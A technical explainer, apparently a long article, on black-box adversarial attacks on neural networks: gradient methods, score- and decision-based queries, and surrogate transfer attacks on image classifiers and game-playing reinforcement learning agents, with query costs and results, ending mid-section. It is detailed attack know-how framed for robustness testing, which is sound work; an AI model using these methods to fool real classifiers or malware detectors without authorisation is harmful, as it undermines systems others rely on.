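# Black-box attacks on neural networks: surrogate gradients, boundary search and their limits against reinforcement learning agents

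## What a black-box robustness test involves

A black-box robustness test measures how easily small changes to an input alter the output of a neural network whose weights the tester cannot read. The tester sends inputs to this network, called the target, and reads its outputs. Each exchange is one query. Common targets include image classifiers, malware detectors and reinforcement learning agents, which choose a sequence of actions to play games or control machines.

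People run such tests because someone may attack the system, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the tests can also find failures too rare for random testing to catch. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, so they would rarely distinguish it from a system that never fails. A search that aims at the failure may find it.

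### Classifiers, perturbations and norms

A classifier is a function $C$ that takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For a greyscale photograph, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, often on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A neural network computes a probability for each label, and the classifier returns the most likely one. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, which is small when the network gives the correct label $y$ a high probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.1 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 when it gives 1%.

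Every input is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space into regions with one label each. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to an input $x$, chosen so that $x+\delta$ falls on the other side of the boundary.

In the best-known case, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, which changed the label given by GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, from "panda" to "gibbon". A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprints the picture with both labels. No value in the image changed by more than 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can hold, so the two pictures look the same to a person.

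Testers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, usually one of these two:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one, so it grows with the number of pixels that change. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) perturbed a frame of the video game Pong by 0.01 in the L-infinity norm and 0.62 in the L2 norm. The frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels. Changing all of them by 0.01 would give an L2 norm of 0.84, and changing roughly 3,800 of them by 0.01 would give 0.62. Both norms are only rough proxies for visibility. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a value of 1 in both, although a viewer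 might well miss it. Carlini and his co-authors concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them on the ground that a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Such a faint change can work because its effects add up across many pixels. Consider a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results, $w^\top x$. A perturbation adds $w^\top\delta$ to the sum. If no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$, the most damaging choice is $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which raises pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. The sum then shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average size of a weight. For the Pong frame and $\epsilon=0.01$, that is about 70 times the average weight, from a change nobody can see. Random noise of the same size affects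 such a model much less, because its effects on the sum mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. An attacker therefore has to find the right direction for the perturbation.

### Access and goals

The difficulty of a robustness test depends on how much the tester knows about the system. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define the usual terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, weights and training data. Black-box access means the tester knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send it queries. Grey-box access falls in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

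Researchers use "black-box" loosely. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, apply it to an attacker who has the agent's training environment and, in one variant, also knows the agent's architecture, its training algorithm and the algorithm's settings. Zhao and colleagues call such set-ups grey-box and use "black-box" only for an attacker with none of these. Even a tester limited to queries may see full probabilities or only the top label, and may have a budget of a hundred queries or a million. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the query budget, along with limits on computation and time, among the assumptions that directly affect an evaluation's outcome. A tester therefore has to list each kind of access the attacker has.

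The same network can look weak or strong depending on the list. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to resist perturbations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. It still labelled 46% of the images correctly under white-box attack, and more than 64% when the attacker had no access to the network. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates measured under different assumptions about the attacker. A network that truly withstands white-box attackers will also withstand black-box ones, who can do nothing the others cannot, but Carlini and colleagues point out that the reverse does not follow.

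A test also needs a goal for the attack, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the two standard definitions. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, $C(x+\delta)\neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the label the attacker chose in advance, $C(x+\delta)=y^*$. Targeted success is harder, since the input has to reach one chosen region rather than any region outside its own. Which goal makes sense depends on the system. Someone attacking a malware detector gains from having a malicious program pass as harmless, but gains nothing from having a harmless program flagged as malicious.

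### FGSM and PGD

A tester who has the network's weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, which gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens. The tester uses this gradient to change the image while the weights stay fixed, whereas training uses gradients to change the weights.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, takes one step:

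$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The linear argument also applies here, with the gradient in place of $w$. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the tester replaces $y$ with the desired label $y^*$ and the plus sign with a minus sign to lower the loss for $y^*$.

FGSM is exact on a linear classifier. Goodfellow and his co-authors tried it on one that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and with $\epsilon=0.25$ the error rose to 99%. The same step size made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of perturbed digits. People can see a shift of 0.25 but still read the digits easily. The method needs only one backward pass through the network, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was designed to be fast rather than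 to find the smallest perturbation that works.

There is also an L2 version, which Huang and colleagues use. It keeps the proportions of the gradient, written $g$ here for short, instead of only its signs:

$$x' = x+\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{d}}{\|g\|_2}\,g$$

The factor $\sqrt d$ makes the two versions comparable, because a perturbation that moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ has L2 length $\epsilon\sqrt d$.

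A real network bends, so the direction that raises the loss at $x$ may be a poor one a little further on. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and his co-authors made a standard attack, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity limit, this means clipping any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ back to the limit. An implementation also keeps brightnesses between 0 and 1.

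PGD can stall at a point that is only locally the worst, so testers restart it from several random positions within the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of a few test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjecture that no other method relying only on gradients will do much better. Against agents, too, attacks that take repeated steps often beat single-step attacks, according to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences in reinforcement learning.

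Both formulas contain $\theta$, which a black-box tester does not have. The tester must either train a copy of the target and compute gradients on the copy, or query the target repeatedly to locate its decision boundary.

### Agents and stacked frames

In reinforcement learning, the network interacts with an environment in a loop. At each step $t$, the environment supplies an observation $s_t$, such as a screen image. The agent's policy $\pi$ maps the observation to an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and the next observation. One full run, such as a game, is an episode. The total reward over an episode is the return, and the agent is trained to increase it. The Atari set-up in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) lets a game run for up to 27,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play.

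An agent has no correct label $y$ to put into the loss. Huang et al. instead used the action that the policy rates highest, in effect assuming that the policy plays well. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future reward of each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. This choice has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they converted the DQN's estimates into probabilities before computing the loss.

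FGSM worked on agents much as it does on classifiers. With white-box access and an L-infinity limit of 0.001, it cut the agents' performance by half or more in many cases. A change that small disappears when the input is rounded to 8 bits, so for this attack the attacker must be able to insert values at a finer precision than an image file holds. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that agents trained by current methods remain vulnerable to crafted inputs.

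The policy usually receives more than one image. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, explains the common remedy, frame stacking, which gives the network several recent frames so that it can infer motion. The format dates from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced DQN. That paper reduced each 210 × 160 colour frame to an 84 × 84 greyscale image and stacked the last four, giving an input of 4 × 7,056 = 28,224 numbers.

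A tester can alter only a quarter of them. The three older frames are already in the agent's memory by the time it makes its next decision, so Zhao and his co-authors perturb the newest frame alone:

$$\hat S_t=(s_t+\delta_t,\; s_{t-1},\; s_{t-2},\; s_{t-3})$$

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) sets the same limit even for attackers with white-box access to the agent. They can read its memory but not rewrite it, on the grounds that rewriting is too strong a power to assume. They still have some influence over the memory if the agent stores frames as received, because a perturbed frame then stays in the stack for the next three decisions.

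A classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect the next photograph, but changing an agent's action changes what it observes next. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, says this makes robustness harder to study in agents because one perturbation can affect actions, later states and the accumulated return. Changing an action does not guarantee a lower return, so the two are separate results.

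### What the tester reports

The tester's job is to report how small a perturbation changes the target's behaviour, what it cost to find, and under what access. Carlini and his co-authors give two common ways to put a number on the first item. One is the smallest perturbation that works, averaged over many inputs:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta:\,C(x+\delta)\neq y}\|\delta\|\Big]$$

The other fixes a size limit $\epsilon$ in advance and asks for the worst loss that any perturbation within it can cause:

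$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Computing either quantity exactly is usually infeasible for a network of realistic size, because the minimum and the maximum are taken over every allowed perturbation. An attack approximates them by searching, and any error makes the network look more robust than it is. The Pong perturbation changed the agent's action and had an L2 norm of 0.62, so the smallest effective perturbation for that frame has a norm of at most 0.62, but it may be a tenth of that.

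By the same logic, a search that finds no perturbation does not prove the target robust, because robustness means that no attack works and a tester can try only some attacks. Mądry and his co-authors acknowledge that one can never be certain a given attack has found the worst input. The search may also fail because of its method. Some defences distort a network's gradients so that FGSM and PGD get no useful direction, but leave the harmful perturbations in place. An attacker who queries the network for its labels instead of using those gradients may still find them.

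## Choosing a family by what the tester can observe

Zhao and colleagues divide black-box attacks into gradient-based and decision-based ones. Gradient-based attacks follow the target's gradients or, if the tester can't access them, those of a surrogate, a network trained to imitate the target. An attack that uses a surrogate relies on perturbations made on one network also changing the output of another. This effect, called transfer, depends on how closely the surrogate matches the target. Decision-based attacks don't use gradients. The tester queries the target to find its decision boundary, then looks for a perturbation near the closest part of it. In practice this takes many queries.

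Zhao and his co-authors used surrogates to attack game-playing agents, mainly because they considered it infeasible to query an agent continuously. They add that a tester could run a decision-based attack on the surrogate, but this would be an odd choice, since the surrogate's gradients are also available and an attack that uses them should work better and converge faster.

Their division has no separate class for a tester who can query the target and read its probabilities. Other authors add one, but they disagree on the other classes.

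### How the taxonomies differ

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks into four classes by the information they need. Gradient-based attacks, such as FGSM, need the target's own gradients. Score-based attacks need its probabilities or its logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities. Transfer-based attacks need information about its training data, which the attacker uses to train a surrogate. Decision-based attacks need only the final output, such as the top label or a transcribed sentence. The paper avoids the older name "oracle attack" for the score-based class because that name does not specify what the attacker sees.

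*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveys 20 attacks, all black-box. It keeps the transfer, score-based and decision-based classes and adds a "non-traditional" class for attacks that do not limit the L2 or L-infinity norm, such as those that change a few pixels, paste a patch over part of the image or recolour the image. An attack can belong to both this class and one of the other three, because this class is defined by the kind of perturbation and the others by the attacker's access.

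*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) divides black-box attacks only by whether the attacker sees full probabilities or just the label, and counts transfer attacks as decision-based. That suits a surrogate trained on the target's labels, but it suits the imitation attack on agents in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) less well, because that surrogate learned from scores, the numerical values the target gave to every available action.

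"Gradient-based" causes the most confusion, because authors mean three different gradients by it:

- For Brendel and his co-authors it is the target's own gradient, so the attack is white-box. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, use "gradient attacks" in the same sense.
- For Zhao and his co-authors, attacking a target whose gradients they cannot see, it is the surrogate's gradient.
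- For Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, it is a gradient that the attacker estimates from the target's replies.

A claim that a network resisted "gradient-based attacks" could therefore refer to any of three quite different tests.

A decision-based attack can still use gradient estimates. HopSkipJump, which Chen and his co-authors introduced, estimates the direction of the target's gradient from labels alone. It takes many small random steps from a point on the decision boundary, records which side each one lands on, reverses the sign of those that land on the original label's side, and averages them all.

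Papers from 2025 and 2026 classify attacks more uniformly. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) separate transfer-based from query-based attacks, then divide the query-based ones by whether a reply contains scores or only a label. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) makes only the first division. The transfer-attack review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) list transfer-based, score-based and decision-based attacks side by side. Both arrangements contain the same classes. Krone and his co-authors instead describe black-box attacks mainly by technique: gradient estimation, random search or transfer.

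There is still no agreed way to classify attacks that combine a surrogate with queries. The review of transfer attacks defines transfer attacks as needing no interaction with the target. Yet according to Mahmood and Rathbun, the attacker in the original surrogate attack queries the target to label the surrogate's training data. A later attack, TREMBA, uses surrogates to train a perturbation generator, then queries the target to search among the generator's outputs. Mahmood and Rathbun classify TREMBA as a score-based attack, whereas *RobustBlack* (2024) treats it as a combination of the two families.

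### Two questions that separate the methods

It helps to ask about the tester's access before asking about technique. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, did this for 164 attacks on image classifiers. They asked whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final input, how much each reply contains, and how good and how plentiful the attacker's own data are. Two questions adapted from theirs settle most of the disputed cases:

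1. What does each reply reveal: a label, or scores?
2. Does the tester spend the queries once in advance, or afresh for every input?

| Each reply reveals | Queries spent once in advance | Queries spent afresh for every input |
|---|---|---|
| A label or action | Surrogate trained on the target's labels | Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump |
| Scores | Surrogate trained on the target's scores | ZOO, SimBA, Square Attack |

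HopSkipJump and a surrogate trained on labels share a row, which is why Chen et al. grouped them, but they fall in different columns. Attacks like TREMBA belong in both columns, and Suya et al. call them hybrid attacks. Some surrogates need no queries. For example, Zhao et al. trained one on recordings of the agent's play.

The second question has a large effect on the number of queries needed. If training a surrogate takes 10,000 queries and a decision-based attack takes 5,000 per image, the decision-based attack needs fewer queries for one image. For 1,000 images, it needs 5 million, while the surrogate still needs 10,000. Attacking through a surrogate is less reliable, however, because the tester can't learn from the target whether a perturbation is working until it is finished. *RobustBlack* reports that query-based attacks generally succeed more often than transfer attacks.

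### Score-based attacks

A score-based attack uses the numbers in each reply to tell whether a trial change has moved the input closer to the boundary. The usual measure is the margin, the score of the correct label $y$ minus the highest score among the other labels:

$$L(x')=f_y(x')-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x')$$

Here $f_k(x')$ is the target's score for label $k$. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines the attack as an attempt to push this margin below zero, within limits on perturbation size and the number of queries. Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.06, a margin of 0.84. If a small change to the input brings them to 0.88 and 0.07, the margin falls to 0.81. A tester who sees only labels would get the same reply both times and not know that the change had helped.

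#### Finite differences

The margin lets the tester estimate a gradient without the weights. The tester brightens one pixel slightly, darkens it by the same amount, and compares the two replies:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small step, and $e_i$ is an input that is 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Repeating this estimate for every pixel gives the whole gradient. The tester can then use it in FGSM or PGD, moving against the gradient to lower the margin. ZOO, one of the best-known score-based attacks, estimates gradients this way. Xiao and his co-authors applied the method to agents.

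The method needs two queries per coordinate. An 84 × 84 game frame has 7,056 pixels, so one gradient takes 14,112 queries, even though the tester perturbs only the newest frame in the stack. PGD needs a new gradient at every step, so ten steps would take 141,120 queries. A 299 × 299 colour photograph has three values per pixel, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries.

There are ways to spend less. Xiao and his co-authors observed that the large values in an image's gradient tend to cluster, so they estimate the gradient at some random pixels first and then around those where it turned out to be large. Other attacks shift all the pixels at once in random directions $u_1,\dots,u_R$ and weight each direction by its effect:

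$$\hat g=\frac1R\sum_{j=1}^{R}\frac{L(x+\mu u_j)-L(x)}{\mu}\,u_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the step size, and the estimate takes $R+1$ queries regardless of image size. With $R=50$ it takes 51 queries, but it is noisy because 50 directions cover little of a space with thousands of dimensions. The Bandits attack improves on such estimates by reusing information from earlier steps and assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

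#### Random search: SimBA and Square Attack

In random search, the tester makes a random change to the image and keeps it if the margin falls, or otherwise discards it and tries another. This doesn't require estimating the gradient, so a single query can reduce the margin, whereas finite differences need thousands of queries before the first step.

SimBA draws its changes from a set of mutually perpendicular directions. In the simplest version, each direction is one pixel, which the attack brightens or darkens by a fixed amount. Because the directions are perpendicular, $k$ accepted steps of length $s$, each in a new direction, produce a perturbation with an L2 norm of $s\sqrt k$. For example, a hundred steps of length 0.2 give a norm of 2.

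Square Attack changes whole blocks of pixels. Mahmood and Rathbun describe the L-infinity version:

1. The attack covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in a stripe by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
2. It picks a square at a random place and adds $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ to each colour channel inside it.
3. It clips any value that now differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. Since the stripes had already moved every value to one limit or the other, the values in the square end up at a limit too.
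4. It queries the target, keeps the square if the margin fell, and returns to step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

Square-shaped changes strongly affect the outputs of convolutional networks, which process a picture in small neighbouring patches and were the standard design for images when the attack appeared. An L2 version of the attack adds pairs of squares with opposite signs, each strongest at its centre.

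Krone and his co-authors compared the two attacks on undefended networks, allowing up to 10,000 queries per image. The first test used small CIFAR-10 photographs and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The other two used larger photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, and a limit of 0.05.

| Target | SimBA: success | SimBA: median queries | Square Attack: success | Square Attack: median queries |
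|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.81% | 116 | 100% | 67 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 84.8% | 1,021 | 99.6% | 31 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 80.4% | 690 | 99.9% | 102 |

A finite-difference estimate of one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 queries, about 90 times Square Attack's median for the whole attack. The medians count only successful attacks, so they make SimBA look more efficient than it is on ImageNet, where it failed on 15% to 20% of the images. Query counts also vary widely between images. Square Attack's median on Inception-v3 was 31 queries, but its mean was 221, and the hardest 5% of images took 2,779 on average. A tester who budgets for the median will run out of queries on the images that the target handles best.

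The team's attack, RIBA, trains a small network on past replies to predict which perturbations will work, and uses its predictions between queries. It beat Square Attack on the CIFAR-10 target, with a median of 50 queries, but needed 66 on Inception-v3. On ViT-B/16, a transformer rather than a convolutional network, its median was lower than Square Attack's but its mean was higher. The CIFAR-10 comparison favours RIBA somewhat, because the team tuned RIBA's settings on that network and ran the other attacks with their suggested settings. A separate trial on a network trained to resist perturbations gives better evidence about score-based attacks in general. RIBA fooled that network on 18% of 100 images, the same share as PGD with full access to the gradients.

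#### When scores mislead

Scores help an attacker only if they respond consistently to small changes in the input. Brendel and his co-authors point out that a defender can spoil numerical gradient estimates by adding randomness to the network, and they expect attacks that read only labels to withstand common defences better. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* argues instead that score-based attacks are generally stronger and harder to defend against. Which type works better depends largely on the defence. For example, if a defender multiplies all the logits by a random positive number, the scores vary between queries, but the highest logit stays the highest, so a decision-based attack still gets the same labels.

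When no defence distorts the target's scores, the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries and decision-based attacks need thousands, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026). A tester who can read scores should therefore start with score-based attacks, and add a decision-based attack if there is reason to think the target distorts its scores.

### Matching the family to the access

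Many services return scores for only the top few labels. Suya et al. adapted score-based attacks to this setting. Their attacks beat the previous best results for it but did worse than existing decision-based attacks, which use only the label. The experiments were preliminary, and the gap may exist because attacks that use partial scores have received little study. For now, a tester with partial scores should also run a decision-based attack.

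The choice also depends on what the tester wants to report. According to the same survey, for neural networks, attacks that estimate gradients are better at finding the smallest perturbation that works. Attacks that don't, such as random search, tend to do better when the tester sets a limit on perturbation size in advance, especially in the L-infinity norm.

| Access to the target | Suitable family | Reason |
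|---|---|---|
| Weights | White-box attack such as PGD | The tester can compute exact gradients. An owner who has agreed to the test may be willing to supply the weights. |
| Scores for every label, and hundreds of queries or more per input | Score-based | Each reply shows whether a trial change helped, even when the label stays the same. |
| Scores for the top few labels, and thousands of queries per input | Decision-based, alongside score-based | Label-only attacks have so far done better than attacks adapted to partial scores. |
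| Label or action only, and thousands of queries per input | Decision-based | A label carries useful information only near the boundary, so the tester has to find the boundary and stay close to it. |
| Queries before the test, but few or none during it | Surrogate trained on the replies | One set of queries serves any number of later inputs. |
| No queries, but recordings of the target, its training data, its environment or a similar public network | Surrogate built from these | The tester can compute gradients without contacting the target, but has no replies with which to correct a poor surrogate. |
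| A surrogate, and some queries for each input | Hybrid | The surrogate suggests promising directions and the replies show which of them work. |

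## Attacking through a copy of the model

In a surrogate attack, the tester computes a perturbation on a network of their own and then tries it on the target. For a classifier, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect inputs of the kind the target handles, such as photographs of traffic signs.
2. Label them. A tester who may query the target uses the target's own labels, mistakes included, because the aim is to copy its decision boundary. A tester who may not query it uses a public dataset for the same task.
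3. Train the surrogate on these labelled inputs, or take a public network that already does the task.
4. Run FGSM or PGD with the surrogate's weights in place of $\theta$, starting from an input that the target labels correctly.
5. Save the perturbed input in a format that the target accepts, submit it once, and record the label.

Small choices in the last two steps can change the result. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, used only images that every network in their study labelled correctly, because if the target already mislabels an image, the error can't be attributed to the perturbation. Saving an image rounds its pixel values. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* notes that several studies skip saving and test perturbations at a precision that no image file would keep.

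The tester submits the perturbed input only once, because adjusting the perturbation after each reply would make the attack query-based. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) follows the same rule in its transfer tests and sends the target no queries until the perturbation is finished.

### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that a tester can train a useful surrogate from about a hundred images and the target's labels. They first tried querying the target with random noise, but the surrogates learned nothing from it, probably because noise looks nothing like the target's usual inputs. They then started from a few real images and used the surrogate itself to choose further queries:

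$$S_{\rho+1}=S_\rho\,\cup\,\big\{x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{C(x)}(x)\big):x\in S_\rho\big\}$$

After $\rho$ rounds, the tester has a set of images $S_\rho$, in which each image $x$ has the label $C(x)$ that the target gave it. In the next round, the tester trains the surrogate on this set. For each image, the tester then computes how $F_{C(x)}(x)$, the surrogate's output for the target's label, changes with each pixel, and makes a new image by moving every pixel a small step $\lambda$ in the direction that increases this output. The target labels the new images, and they join the set for the following round. The method is called Jacobian-based augmentation, after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. It moves the images in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, because labels from the target are most useful there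 for correcting the surrogate.

Every round doubles the set, so $n$ starting images require $n\cdot2^\rho$ queries over $\rho$ rounds, or 6,400 for a hundred images and six rounds. To stop the doubling, the team switched after the first $\sigma$ rounds to extending a random sample of $\kappa$ images per round, which requires $n\cdot2^\sigma+\kappa(\rho-\sigma)$ queries. With $\sigma=3$ and $\kappa=400$, ten rounds starting from a hundred images take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. The team also flipped the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds. In a test with a neural network as the target, this raised the share of test images on which surrogate and target agreed from 78% to 89% after nine rounds.

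The team tried the attack on classifiers hosted by three companies. They uploaded MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and each service trained a model automatically without revealing the weights. The model from MetaMind, one of the three companies, labelled 95% of ordinary digits correctly. Starting from 150 digits that this model had not trained on, the team built a surrogate that was right on 81% of test digits. When they perturbed 10,000 digits by running FGSM on the surrogate with $\epsilon=0.3$, MetaMind's model mislabelled 84.24% of them. A second surrogate, which started from 100 digits the team drew on a laptop trackpad, was right on only 67% of test digits, but MetaMind's model still mislabelled 78.72% of the digits perturbed with it.

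Against Amazon and Google, the team compared two kinds of surrogate, a neural network and logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. The percentages are the shares of perturbed digits that the target mislabelled:

| Queries to train the surrogate | Amazon: neural network | Amazon: logistic regression | Google: neural network | Google: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
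| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself logistic regression, which helps explain why the linear surrogate did so well with only 800 queries.

These rates are weak evidence about current systems. Classifying digits is an easy task, and $\epsilon=0.3$ lets each pixel change by almost a third of the brightness range. Tests on photographs often use a limit of 16/255, or about 0.063. Amazon's model also mislabelled about 8% of the unperturbed digits.

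### Why perturbations transfer

The simplest explanation uses a linear target. Suppose that an input lies at distance 1 from the target's decision boundary. The target's gradient points straight at the boundary, so a perturbation of length 1 in that direction reaches it. The tester follows the surrogate's gradient instead, which makes an angle $\theta$ with the target's. A perturbation of length $t$ then covers only $t\cos\theta$ of the distance, so the tester needs

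$$t\ge\frac{1}{\cos\theta}$$

Suppose the target's decision boundary is flat and a perturbation of length 1 along the target's gradient would reach it. A perturbation along the surrogate's gradient must have length 2 if the cosine between the two gradients is 0.5, and length 10 if the cosine is 0.1. A perturbation can therefore fail on the target because it points in a poor direction or because it is too short. The surrogate with cosine 0.5 never succeeds under a size limit of 1.5 but always succeeds under a limit of 2, so a transfer rate means little without the size limit.

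Even a cosine of 0.1 is far better than chance. The squares of the $d$ components of a unit vector sum to 1, so they average $1/d$, and a random direction has a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt d$ with the target's gradient, ignoring sign. In an 84 × 84 game frame, $d$ is 7,056 and the typical cosine is 1/84, so a random perturbation must be about 84 times as long as one along the gradient to reach the boundary. Half of all random directions also lead away from the boundary.

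FGSM follows the signs of the gradient, so its effect depends on how many signs the surrogate gets right. Suppose all the target's weights have the same size and the surrogate gets a fraction $p$ of their signs right. Each wrong sign cancels a right one, which leaves $2p-1$ of the full effect. If 60% of the signs are right, the attack has a fifth of the full effect and needs five times the $\epsilon$ to make up the difference.

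Papernot and colleagues found that, in their digit classifiers, the signs of the surrogate's and target's gradients matched more often than chance on pixels near the centre of the image, where the digits are. The match improved as the surrogate trained. Surrogates with fewer matching signs also produced perturbations that transferred less well.

The linear account fits photographs less well. Liu and colleagues compared five networks trained on ImageNet and found that for most images the cosines between the networks' gradients were close to 0, yet most untargeted perturbations still transferred. Part of the explanation may be that, in so many dimensions, a cosine close to 0 can still be much larger than chance. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/388 in size. A cosine of 0.05 would be 19 times larger.

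The perturbations were also fairly large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. The networks' decision boundaries were more alike than their gradients. For one photograph, the team plotted the boundaries of all five networks on a plane through the image, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. The five boundaries lay close together, and all were nearer along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. This held even when the team moved backwards along the gradient, which should have made the correct label more probable. That could not happen in a linear model, so the curvature of real networks must account for some of the transfer.

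### Agreement on labels is not agreement on gradients

A tester might expect a surrogate that gives the same labels as the target to have similar gradients too. Ordinary inputs can't guarantee this, because they cover only a small part of the input space. Take two linear classifiers with two inputs each. The target computes $x_1+3x_2$, the surrogate computes $x_1-3x_2$, and both choose the label by whether the result is positive. If $x_2$ is 0 in every ordinary input, as a corner pixel might be in a set of digits on a black background, the classifiers agree every time. Their gradients are $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$, with a cosine of

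$$\frac{1\cdot1+3\cdot(-3)}{\sqrt{10}\cdot\sqrt{10}}=-0.8$$

A perturbation that moves an input towards the surrogate's boundary moves it away from the target's. Additional ordinary data would never reveal the problem, but querying the target with $x_2$ changed could. For example, at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0.5$, the target's result is 2.5 and the surrogate's is −0.5, so the labels differ. Jacobian-based augmentation helps because it obtains the target's labels for images that no ordinary dataset contains.

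The ImageNet comparison had the same mismatch, since all five networks correctly labelled the 100 images Liu and colleagues used, but their gradients on those images were almost perpendicular to each other. In a traffic-sign test by Papernot and colleagues, perturbations computed on a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two surrogates with 71%. A tester with several networks for the same task can check transfer more directly by computing perturbations on some of them and trying them on another.

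### Using several surrogates

Liu and colleagues did exactly this with their five networks. Each network in turn played the target while the other four served together as the surrogate. For a targeted attack with desired label $y^*$, the method searches for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i\,p_i(y^*\mid x')\Big)$$

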